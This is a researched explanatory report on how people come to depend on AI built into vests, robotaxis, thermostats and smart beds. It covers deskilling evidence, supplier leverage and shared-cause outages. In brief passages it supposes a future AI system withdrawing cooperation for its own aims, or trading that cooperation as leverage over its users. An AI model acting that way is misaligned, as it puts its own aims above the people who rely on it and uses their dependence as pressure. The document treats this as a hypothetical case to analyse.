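# Dependence on AI in everyday devices, and what happens if it stops cooperating

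## What embedded AI is and what dependence on it means

Embedded AI is artificial intelligence that senses, decides or acts inside a physical product such as a garment, a car, a house or a robot. The program may run on a chip in the product or on a server in another country. Either way, the owner sees a jacket or a thermostat, and after a while gives it no more thought than a light switch.

Someone who uses such a product for years may lose whatever they relied on before it. A driver who stops driving gets worse at it, and a bus route that nobody rides closes. A person's fallback is whatever they would still have if the system were gone: a skill, a manual control, another device, or another person. Dependence is the loss they would suffer if they had only that fallback. Withdrawal is any end to the system's cooperation with its user, whether through a breakdown, a decision by the company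 behind the product, a refusal built in by its designers, or a choice by the AI system itself.

### How a computer disappears into an object

The idea that computers would blend into ordinary objects is older than the AI that now runs in them. Mark Weiser, of Xerox's research laboratory PARC in California, called it ubiquitous computing. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), he argued that the most profound technologies are the ones people stop noticing. His first example was writing, since people take in a street sign at a glance without deciding to read it. He attributed this to human psychology, saying that people stop being aware of something once they have learned it well enough.

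Weiser's second example was the electric motor. Around 1900, a typical workshop had a single engine that drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Cheap small motors then made it possible to give each machine its own, and later to put many motors into one machine. He counted twenty-two motors and twenty-five solenoids (coils that move a part when current flows) in the shop manual of a typical car. A driver who paid close attention might notice each time one ran, but would gain nothing by it.

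Weiser's group built prototypes in three sizes, from badges an inch across to wall displays, and aimed at hundreds of computers per room. Doors opened only to the right badge, and telephone calls were forwarded to wherever people were in the building. "No revolution in artificial intelligence is needed," Weiser wrote, because a computer can do a good deal if it merely knows which room it is in. Knowing the room is not enough for present products such as a vest that must tell a crash from a pothole or a car that must find its way through traffic.

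The essay also notes that the operating systems of 1991 had to be shut down before anyone could add hardware. In a room where devices come and go, Weiser wrote, "you'll never be able to shut off everything in the room at once." He meant this as an engineering problem, but it now also bears on dependence, because a household that has lost track of its computers doesn't know what it would miss without them.

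The motor analogy explains the invisibility well, but it fails in one respect: many products with AI in them depend on their maker after the sale, which a wiper motor does not. In the essay *Trusted and Trustworthy AI* (December 2023), Schneier starts from the classical definition of a robot as something that senses, thinks and acts, and observes that these parts are no longer in one body. The sensors and motors are spread around the environment, and the processing happens somewhere else. Schneier concludes that if such systems run everything, it matters a great deal who controls them.

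### Four products and how many people use them

Klim's *Ai-1 Rally Airbag Vest* is a motorcyclist's vest with an airbag inside and a small computer at the back, the In&box, made by the French company In&motion. According to slides from In&motion, the box's sensors measure the rider's position 1,000 times a second, and its algorithm checks for a loss of balance from which the rider cannot recover. Detection and inflation together take less than 60 milliseconds. Corsedimoto's *EICMA 2025* (2025), a report from the Milan motorcycle show, states that more than 120,000 riders worldwide have In&motion airbags, which are used in over fifty products from twelve brands. The number of riders is a publicity figure, so it is a rough estimate at best.

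The numbers for vehicles are larger and better documented. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which cites TechCrunch. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports 15 million trips in 2025, three times the year before, and service in 15 US cities by October 2026. The most reliable count comes from filings with California's Public Utilities Commission, which show 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week, 50% more than in September 2025 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

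The thermostat is the standard example in homes. Learning thermostats such as Google's Nest already set the heating based on a household's past habits. Schneier forecast a thermostat that would heat the home according to who is in which room and where they are likely to go next, and would negotiate with the power company over when to charge the car.

Delivery drones are one type of robot that has reached ordinary households. Pichai (2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) told investors in July that Wing, Alphabet's drone company, had completed more than a million home deliveries and that its partners included Walmart, DoorDash and Papa Johns.

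These numbers are still small relative to the populations they come from. Most people who ride in a Waymo car today could get home some other way, and most who receive a parcel by drone could walk to a shop. The important question is what happens to these alternatives as the numbers grow.

### The chain behind one command

Imagine a resident who tells an AI-run thermostat to make the house warmer. In a product that relies on its supplier's servers, the command passes six links:

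1. A sensor, here a microphone, picks up the words.
2. A controller in the device turns the sound into data and decides where to send it.
3. A network carries the data out of the house: the router, the internet provider and everything beyond.
4. A hosted model, which is an AI model on the supplier's servers, works out what the resident wants.
5. An account or licence check confirms that the resident is a valid customer and the device a supported one.
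6. An actuator, the part that moves or switches something, turns on the boiler.

If any one of the six links stops working, the house stays cold. Suppose each link works 99% of the time and the links fail independently. All six then work together 0.99^6, or about 94%, of the time, so the service is unavailable for about three weeks a year. At 99.9% per link, it is unavailable for about two days a year. In practice, the links may not be independent, because those that share a server or a power supply tend to fail together.

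Products differ in which connections they need when they have to act. The In&box contains both its sensors and its crash-detection algorithm. Klim states that rider data reach In&motion's cloud only through a phone app on WiFi, not live during a ride, so a network failure mid-ride does not affect crash detection. In&motion pools data from many riders in the cloud and uses them to update the algorithm.

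The vest's airbag can stop working if the rider doesn't pay for its crash-detection service, which rents for $12 a month or $120 a year. After a missed payment, the airbag works as before for a 30-day grace period, and the rider receives notices about the payment. It then stops detecting crashes, and the rider can't switch it to its ride-ready state until they pay. Klim promises on its page that In&motion will not turn off a vest mid-ride for any reason, even if the grace period ends during the ride, and that warning lights show when the airbag is inactive. Riders can avoid recurring payments by buying the box and service outright for $399. The airbag also depends on a battery that lasts about 25 hours and a gas inflator that must be replaced after every deployment. If the airbag doesn't inflate, the vest's chest and back pads still absorb some impact.

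A Waymo car also depends on people, whom the list leaves out. The car drives with its own computers, but when it meets a situation it cannot resolve, remote staff help it, a service known as remote assistance. Hubbard counts 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. That was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter, although a much larger share of the driving was without passengers. The need for human help therefore grows with the miles the fleet drives. A fleet cut off from its remote staff would have to handle those cases alone or stop.

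### Four ways cooperation can end

A break in the chain can come about in four ways, and the difference between them lies in who decides.

In a failure, nobody decides to stop the system. A sensor gets dirty, a server crashes, or a program misreads the road. In a supplier cut-off, the company that makes, hosts, updates or licenses the system ends the service, as In&motion does after a month without payment. In a designed refusal or override, the system works as its designers intended but doesn't do what the user asked. For example, a car brakes although the driver is pressing the accelerator, or an ignition lock keeps the engine off because the driver's breath contains alcohol. Finally, a system might choose to stop for some aim of its own, although it could continue and nobody had told it to stop.

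The first three are ordinary events. No garment, car, house or robot is known to have done the last, and the case for expecting it concerns future systems. The person who depends on the product may be unable to tell which of the four has occurred, because a vest that has stopped working looks the same in each case. Anyone who claims that a machine "chose" to withdraw therefore has to rule out a fault, a supplier's decision and a designer's rule first, since those are far more common.

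Real cases can also mix the categories. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report, describes one from November 2026. On 5 November three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction zone. The next day, a Waymo car on a San Francisco freeway tried to get around police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles judged the cars an immediate danger to public safety and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market that had them (the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin) but continued its tests with specialists behind the wheel.

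So it began as a failure. A regulator ended the service for passengers in Los Angeles, and the supplier ended it for passengers in Phoenix, where a California order has no force. City rides continued in both places.

An earlier freeway pause, from May to the end of July 2026, gives some idea of how a partial withdrawal affects users who still have good alternatives. Waymo's weekly rides in California peaked at 330,400 in April, then fell to roughly 315,000 in June and to around 288,000 in July and August by Hubbard's calculation, before jumping in September. Hubbard notes that the dip coincides with the pause, though a slow summer may account for part of it. Even if the pause caused the whole decline, ridership fell by about an eighth. Riders were not stranded during those months because they could still use surface streets or other cars.

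### Measuring dependence

Dependence is different from misplaced trust, and either can arise without the other. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in the use of language models. Overreliance is trusting a system beyond its abilities, for instance by accepting a wrong answer. Overdependence is a pattern that can develop with long use, in which people substitute the system for their own judgment and learning.

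People can depend on AI, in the sense that they would be worse off if it were withdrawn, without having made a mistake. A passenger who trusts a robotaxi exactly as much as its crash record warrants has judged it correctly, but may still be unable to drive in ten years.

A small amount of algebra makes this precise. Let A be the value a person gets each year with the system, B0 the yearly value of the fallback on the day of adoption, and B(t) the value of the fallback t years later. Then:

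- Adoption gains A − B0.
- Withdrawal after t years costs A − B(t), and this is the person's dependence at that time.

The two are equal on the first day. They diverge as the fallback gets worse, either because skills fade without practice or because other people stop offering the old service.

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. The system has a value of A = 100 and the old way starts at B0 = 80, which gives the system a useful but modest advantage. The fallback then decays towards a floor of 20 at a continuous rate of 30% a year, so B(t) = 20 + 60 × e^(−0.3t).

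| Years since adoption | Fallback B(t) | Cost of withdrawal A − B(t) | Absence at which adoption stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100% |
| 1 | 64 | 36 | 56% |
| 2 | 53 | 47 | 42% |
| 5 | 33 | 67 | 30% |
| 10 | 23 | 77 | 26% |

After five years, the person who gained 20 by adopting the device stands to lose about 67. The original benefit accounts for 20 of that. The remaining 47 is damage to the fallback, which leaves the person that far below where they were before they bought it.

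Buying the system is usually not a mistake. If it is absent for a fraction q of the time, the user's average is (1 − q) × A + q × B(t), while someone who never adopted it has B0. These are equal when q = (A − B0) / (A − B(t)), which is the last column of the table. In year five, the system would have to be absent about 30% of the time before the user did worse than someone who never adopted it. The thermostat with six links at 99% each is absent about 6% of the time, so its owner still averages about 96, compared with 80 for the neighbour who kept the old dial.

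Adopting embedded AI can bring considerable benefits. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports Waymo's safety data for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In that data, its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 82% fewer. Waymo compiled the comparison and has an interest in the result. But if it is even roughly right, a person who refuses to ride for fear of becoming dependent accepts a higher risk of injury today.

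Sensible individual choices add up to heavy dependence. If a million people make the choice with these numbers, each of them chooses well and is better off in an ordinary year, but now has 67 to lose. If one event can take the system from all of them, the total at risk is more than three times the total they gained, and none of them decided to take a risk of that size. Each person's choice also affects other people's fallbacks, which no individual's calculation includes. A taxi driver who loses half the customers to robotaxis may quit, which leaves fewer taxis even for people who never rode in a robotaxi.

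The biggest weakness of the 30% threshold is that it counts every hour of absence equally. That may be acceptable for a thermostat in mild weather, but an airbag vest that is absent for only 1% of the year could still leave its owner to die in a crash during that time.

The threshold also assumes that the system comes back. Suppose instead that it disappears for good after five years, and that the user recovers the old ability at the same 30% rate at which it faded. The user gains 5 × 20 = 100 points over the five years of use but loses about 155 while returning to 80, and so ends up behind a person who never adopted the system. On these assumptions, adoption is a net gain only if the system lasts more than nine years. People often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, which would shorten that period. Still, depending on a product that may vanish carries a different risk from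 depending on one that will stay on the market with occasional faults, even if both work well today.

The example can also be too pessimistic. The fallback need not drop to 20, since a driver who takes the wheel once a week keeps some of the skill. A large loss of skill may also not matter much. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the pocket calculator, which arguably made people slower at mental arithmetic but gave them a highly reliable tool for a narrow skill in which errors seldom do much harm. They see language models differently, because the abilities at stake are broad and the models are not yet reliably right. An embedded product can resemble either case, so the values in the formula have to be estimated for each product.

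### Leverage without withdrawal

Dependence as described so far harms the user only if the AI is withdrawn. But a supplier can profit from that dependence without withdrawing anything.

The classic statement of dependence is *Power-Dependence Relations*, by the sociologist Emerson (1962). He argued that power belongs to a relation rather than to a person or group, so saying that someone has power is empty until one says over whom. One party's power over another comes from the other's dependence on it, and Emerson treated the two as equal. A party's dependence rises with how much it cares about the goals the other side controls, and falls with how easily it could reach those goals elsewhere, after accounting for the drawbacks of going elsewhere.

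The letters above fit this closely. A reflects how much a user cares, and B(t) is what the user could get elsewhere, minus the trouble of getting it. Emerson left exactly how the two combine to be settled by measurement, and the difference A − B(t) is one simple choice.

He defined power as the amount of resistance a party could potentially overcome, so a party can have power without using it. That power becomes visible only when the stronger party demands something the weaker one would rather refuse. A supplier that has charged a fair price for ten years without trouble may therefore still have leverage that it has not used.

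A bargaining example illustrates how much the supplier can gain from the user's dependence. The user and supplier divide the 100 that the system produces. If they fail to agree, the user gets the fallback B(t) and the supplier gets nothing from this user. A common assumption in bargaining theory is that the parties split equally whatever the deal adds to their fallbacks. The user then receives B(t) + (100 − B(t)) / 2, and the supplier receives (100 − B(t)) / 2, which is half of the user's dependence.

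On the day of adoption, the user gets 90 and the supplier 10. After five years, the user gets about 67 and the supplier about 33. The product has not changed and service has never been interrupted, but the supplier charges more because the user's fallback has fallen from 80 to 33.

The user's 67 is also less than the 80 they had before adopting. With these numbers, the user's share falls below 80 after about sixteen months. From then on, the user would have been better off never adopting, but is still better off staying, because leaving now would give them only 33.

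Suppliers post one price for everybody rather than haggling with each customer, so a company that wants new customers, who still have good fallbacks, cannot charge as if everyone were trapped. Competition also helps, since a rival's product is a fallback and raises B(t), but only if the rival offers a real alternative to the part the customer depends on. A motorcyclist unhappy with In&motion's terms could sell the Klim vest and buy a Furygan or a Held. Corsedimoto lists both among the brands that use In&motion technology, so the rider may still depend on In&motion for the part that detects the crash.

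A supplier whose customers cannot easily leave may demand things other than money, such as more of their data or their consent to new terms. Emerson deliberately did not limit power to any one area of life. He wrote that someone who depends on another person for love and respect might let that person draw them into crime. Some customers will adjust to a supplier's demand by deciding that they do not mind it. Emerson called this kind of change in values "cost reduction" because it makes the demand less painful, but he pointed out that it need not alter the imbalance, so a customer who has accepted one demand can be just as exposed to the next.

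On his account, the balance shifts when one of the two dependences changes. Users can reduce their own dependence by caring less about what the system provides or by developing other sources for it, which in the terms above means keeping B(t) high. They can increase the company's dependence on them by giving it a stronger reason to value them, or by combining so that it has nowhere else to sell. A single subscriber has almost no power over a company with 120,000 subscribers, but all 120,000 acting together would have considerable power, because the company would then have almost no fallback either.

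Emerson's actors are persons or groups, which clearly includes suppliers. It is less clear whether an AI system could also be an actor. A thermostat program with no aims has nothing to demand, so however much a household depends on it, all the leverage belongs to the company that runs it. The program would have leverage of its own only if it had aims and could trade its cooperation to advance them.

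## How people lose the ability to manage without a system

People can lose their fallback while the product that replaced it still works perfectly. Their skills fade, or they never learn them. Their attention drifts, so they can't take over in time even if they still know how. The alternatives also disappear as manufacturers drop manual controls, employers let spare staff go, and the people who knew the old method retire. Most of the measurements come from pilots, doctors, programmers and school pupils, so applying them to car or thermostat owners is extrapolation.

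### What automation leaves for people to do

The usual starting point is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operators to monitor the machine and do the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. When the machine fails, something is usually wrong with the plant as well, so operators need more skill than on a normal day, but they have had very little practice after years of watching.

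Bainbridge illustrated this with studies of manual control. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments. A beginner overcorrects, so the output swings above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of when and how strongly to act, so a veteran who has spent years at a monitor may perform like a beginner. The veteran also can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections.

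Knowledge of how the plant behaves is also harder to recall when it is seldom used. Operators gain it by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons can't replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would have no chance to acquire.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in training. An airline can pay for simulator sessions, but the owner of a self-driving car gets none and probably wouldn't attend them if they were offered. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies she described in 1983 persisted.

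Bainbridge's paper was mainly an argument. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, provides measurements from 18 experiments. People with more automation performed better and had less to do while it worked, but when it failed they did worse, and they had a poorer grasp of the situation. The harm was most likely once the automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing the action for them. A map that shows a traffic jam would therefore be less likely to cause this harm than a car that picks the route and drives it. Experiments like these are usually short, so they reveal more about attention than about skills that fade over years.

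For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put sixteen airline pilots who were long-term users of automation in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of it they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand flying were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks.

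This supports Bainbridge on knowledge but less so on manual control, which held up better than she expected. The sample was small, and the study did not follow the pilots from before they used automation, so it can't show how much they had lost.

### Doctors who lose the AI for a day

A direct way to measure how well people manage without AI is to take it away from those who are used to it. Researchers have done this in colonoscopy, where a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

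Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after it. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

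Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its size is very uncertain. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the effect.

At the same time, however, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have been seeing different patients or working more hurriedly. Budzyń and colleagues list this as a possible confounder and had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

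With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, better than the 22.4% without it but below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. The team suggests that AI may look more useful in trials than it is, because the doctors in the comparison group have got worse. But if the patients of early 2022 had fewer adenomas, both rates would also have been lower than before, and the AI would still have added about three points. The adjustment for age and sex makes this less likely but can't rule it out, since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

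Doctors found 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods. These are the more dangerous growths, so the doctors may have been missing mainly the less urgent ones, though with numbers this small, a real change could have gone undetected.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a rougher measure that needs no laboratory analysis.

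| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed reliably from where it had started. Six doctors ended lower than they began, five ended higher, and two ended about the same.

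That is reassuring, but the trial could have missed a loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and ordinary learning may have hidden some of the loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. They also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

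Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that may reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish decline could therefore be temporary. If so, it would be more a lapse of attention than a lost skill, with doctors used to a marker on the screen searching less carefully on days without one. Budzyń and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment that fits this explanation, in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI support.

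A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, also found that detection without AI did not decline after doctors started using it. Pedersen's team warns that the study ran for three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. So the best-known example of doctors losing a skill to AI rests on one before-and-after comparison that later work has not reproduced.

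### Skills that people never learn

A beginner who learns with AI may never acquire the skill that an experienced doctor had before AI arrived. The evidence is stronger for beginners than for experienced doctors because researchers can randomly assign learners to use AI or not.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment on mathematics at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes and four ninety-minute sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and some with neither. All then took a test without AI.

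Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Bastani and colleagues concluded that these students had used it as a crutch. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems but scored about the same on the test as those without AI.

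In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without it about 65%, so the AI users scored roughly a quarter lower. The paper gives the difference as 17%, but its figure of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The AI users finished only about two minutes faster on average, which could be due to chance, but all of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

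Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
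| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33%. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69%, which is no worse than the developers who had no AI. This suggests that people in the top rows lost the skill because they handed over the thinking. But the participants chose how to work, and those who asked good questions might have learned most anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from only two people.

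Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, acknowledges in its account of the study that a quiz taken minutes after a task may not predict long-term skill. The result does run against Anthropic's commercial interest, since the company sells AI coding tools. Other researchers have relied heavily on this small experiment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), for example, finds that cohorts of users differ in how they practise, but its data can't show that AI caused the difference, so it cites the experiment's results from 52 developers as causal evidence.

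Learners may not notice what they haven't learned. The Turkish students were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, which is published by the business school where some of the researchers work. Shen and Tamkin's developers judged their learning more accurately, since those with AI reported learning less. This matters because people who know they can't do something without the machine can prepare for its absence.

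### Taking over in time

A person can keep all the skills needed to take over from a system and still fail to notice that it has stopped working. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. She therefore considered it humanly impossible to monitor a reliable machine for rare faults and thought an automatic alarm had to do it, which leaves open who would notice if the alarm failed.

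Plant managers tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings at regular intervals. Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A car that makes the driver touch the steering wheel every so often has a similar weakness, because a hand on the wheel does not prove that the driver is paying attention to the traffic.

Someone who does notice the failure still needs to understand the situation. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A person who suddenly has to take over from automation does not have that time and must act on very little information.

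Drivers have far less time to take over than plant operators. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) timed how long people in a driving simulator took to resume control when the car prompted them in non-emergency conditions. Some needed about two seconds and others more than twenty, and drivers busy with another task generally took longer. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 60 metres in two seconds and more than 600 in twenty.

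These drivers could choose their own pace, so the slowest times don't show how quickly they would react in an emergency. But after taking the wheel, a driver also needs to know what is in the next lane and why the car stopped driving itself. A system that warns two seconds before a collision and depends on the driver to prevent it has no fallback in practice, whatever the manual says about the driver's responsibility.

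The World Road Association (PIARC) guidance *Automation and Human Factors* advises designers not to automate so much that users get bored. This may help with driver assistance, but it conflicts with what buyers want from a self-driving car. Bainbridge, by contrast, wrote that a process should stop automatically if stopping is cheap and simple, and that the response must also be automatic if the process can fail within seconds. If nobody can build a reliable response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built.

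Waymo's remote staff, like a driver who takes over, have to make sense of a street they were not watching a moment ago. The cars now send requests for help often enough to give staff plenty of practice, and Bainbridge noted that frequent alarms keep operators experienced. If the cars improve until they rarely need help, the remaining requests will probably be stranger, and each worker will have seen fewer of them.

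### Alternatives that disappear

Removing manual controls makes both skill and attention irrelevant. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a car with no steering wheel or pedals, so even a skilled and attentive driver riding in it could not take over the driving.

A manufacturer has good reasons to leave such parts out, since they cost money, take up space, and let untrained people interfere. The same reasoning applies to a spare worker who is needed twice a year or an old machine that somebody has to maintain. These savings look sensible until the new system fails and the missing part, worker or machine is needed.

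People are a fallback as well. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed 13 junior software developers, who used to resolve technical doubts through documentation, online forums and more experienced colleagues. Twelve of the 13 had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose, because AI answered those questions. The juniors still asked about the business and the overall design of the software. Most also considered learning through AI shallower. Thirteen interviews can't show how common this is, but they show that this fallback can weaken even while senior colleagues are still available.

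Companies may have too few experts to check the AI's work once those seniors leave, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). If AI reduces the demand for junior developers and gives the remaining ones fewer chances to learn, companies will train fewer replacements. The paper calls this the skill pipeline problem. It argues that teaching juniors to write instructions for the AI would not be a simple solution, because writing precise instructions already requires a deep understanding of code.

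*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) explains why a company might let this happen unintentionally. AI produces plausible work, and managers conclude that it has replaced the skill needed to do that work. They hire fewer people, which saves money immediately. As staff leave, the company loses their knowledge of why its systems were built the way they were. When something breaks, it discovers that it can no longer make the repair. Rohde offers no new data, and neither of these two accounts measures how fast the expertise disappears. A company could also respond to a shortage of senior staff by spending more on training.

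Individuals have little control over this kind of loss. Someone afraid of forgetting how to drive can practice every Sunday, but one person can't keep a bus route running. Someone with an old car needs enough other people to own one for garages to stock the parts. A remaining alternative can also have much less capacity than people think. If a town's last ten taxis are enough on a normal day, everyone may feel that they have a fallback, but there won't be enough taxis if everyone needs one at once.

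### When losing a skill costs nothing

Few people today can shoe a horse, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. Most skills that technology has replaced are like this. People used the time they saved for something more useful, and preserving every old skill would leave little time for anything else. If a system is reliable and will stay available, having a weak fallback does almost no practical harm.

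Some people also had no fallback to lose. A blind passenger who takes a robotaxi alone never had the option of driving. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) analyzes answers from 331 software developers about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. Their answers included new kinds of work as well as faster work. If the AI went away, these people would lose something valuable, but they would mostly still be able to do what they could before they had it.

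Much of the evidence for harm is also open to question. The Polish colonoscopy result may come from a change in patients. Students often score higher on assignments where they can use AI than in supervised exams without it, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap does not measure the effect of AI. The randomised experiments are better evidence, but they lasted only hours and used older chatbots. In those experiments, a chatbot designed as a tutor did not measurably harm test scores, and developers who asked for explanations did well.

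These are good reasons to doubt that AI generally makes people incompetent, but they are weaker evidence that withdrawing it would be harmless. The horse example works because cars replaced horses over decades and nobody suddenly took all the cars away. If a system disappears, its past reliability doesn't help people who then need the old skill.

The comparison also assumes that the lost skill is narrow. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that critical thinking is broad, because people need it to evaluate every kind of information, including the AI's own answers. Someone who has lost it may not be able to tell that the AI is wrong, and so may keep relying on it. This is still more a concern than an established effect, since a quiz on a programming library measures a much narrower skill.

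### Skills that matter at the moment of withdrawal

The skills worth worrying about are those people would need before they could relearn them or get help. Someone who has forgotten how to read a paper map can relearn it in an afternoon at home, but that is too slow if their phone dies in the mountains at dusk.

People usually have to notice that a system has failed before they can take over from it. Casner's pilots had trouble recognising failed instruments, and the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind developers without AI on questions about finding errors in code. The comparison between question types was exploratory, so it is only a hint. The result is plausible, though, because people learn to recognise faults by running into them, and the developers without AI met more errors during the task and had to fix them on their own.

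Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller may hide a developing problem by compensating for it until the problem is too large to control. For example, a smart thermostat could keep a house warm for weeks by running a failing boiler longer and longer, and the family would not learn of the fault until the boiler stopped.

After that, the useful skill depends on the product. A rider cannot do the job of an airbag vest, so they need to check the warning light before setting off and know what it means. A driver whose car hands back control on a motorway needs to steer, brake and judge the surrounding traffic within seconds. A passenger in a robotaxi with no controls needs to know how to open the door and whether it is safe to get out. In the cold house, somebody needs to know where the boiler's manual switch is, if it still has one.

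## Why many devices stop at once

In a common-cause failure, one fault stops many devices at once because they share a part, a program or a service. This makes withdrawal more harmful because people often fall back on another device of the same kind or on somebody else's spare time, and both run out when everyone needs them together. If one family's boiler fails, a neighbour can lend them a heater and an engineer may come the same day, but if every boiler in town fails that evening, the neighbour needs the heater and the engineer has thousands of other calls.

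Devices with embedded AI are prone to failing together because a maker usually puts the same program in all its products and connects them to the same servers. Within six months, shared causes disrupted many smart beds at once in the United States and many robotaxis at once in San Francisco and Wuhan.

### Beds that stayed hot

Eight Sleep sells the Pod, a mattress cover costing $2,000 or more that heats and cools the bed, along with a base that can raise the sleeper's back. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*, the Pod relies on a cloud algorithm to regulate the temperature. Eight Sleep runs the algorithm on servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

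At around 3 a.m. Eastern Time on Monday, 20 October 2025, a cluster of AWS servers known as US-EAST-1 went down. According to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*, customers of the British banks Lloyds and Halifax couldn't get into their accounts, and United Airlines' check-in stopped working. Eight Sleep's beds stayed at their last temperature and position. Some people lay on a mattress with the heat turned up, others couldn't recline theirs, and one woman unplugged hers.

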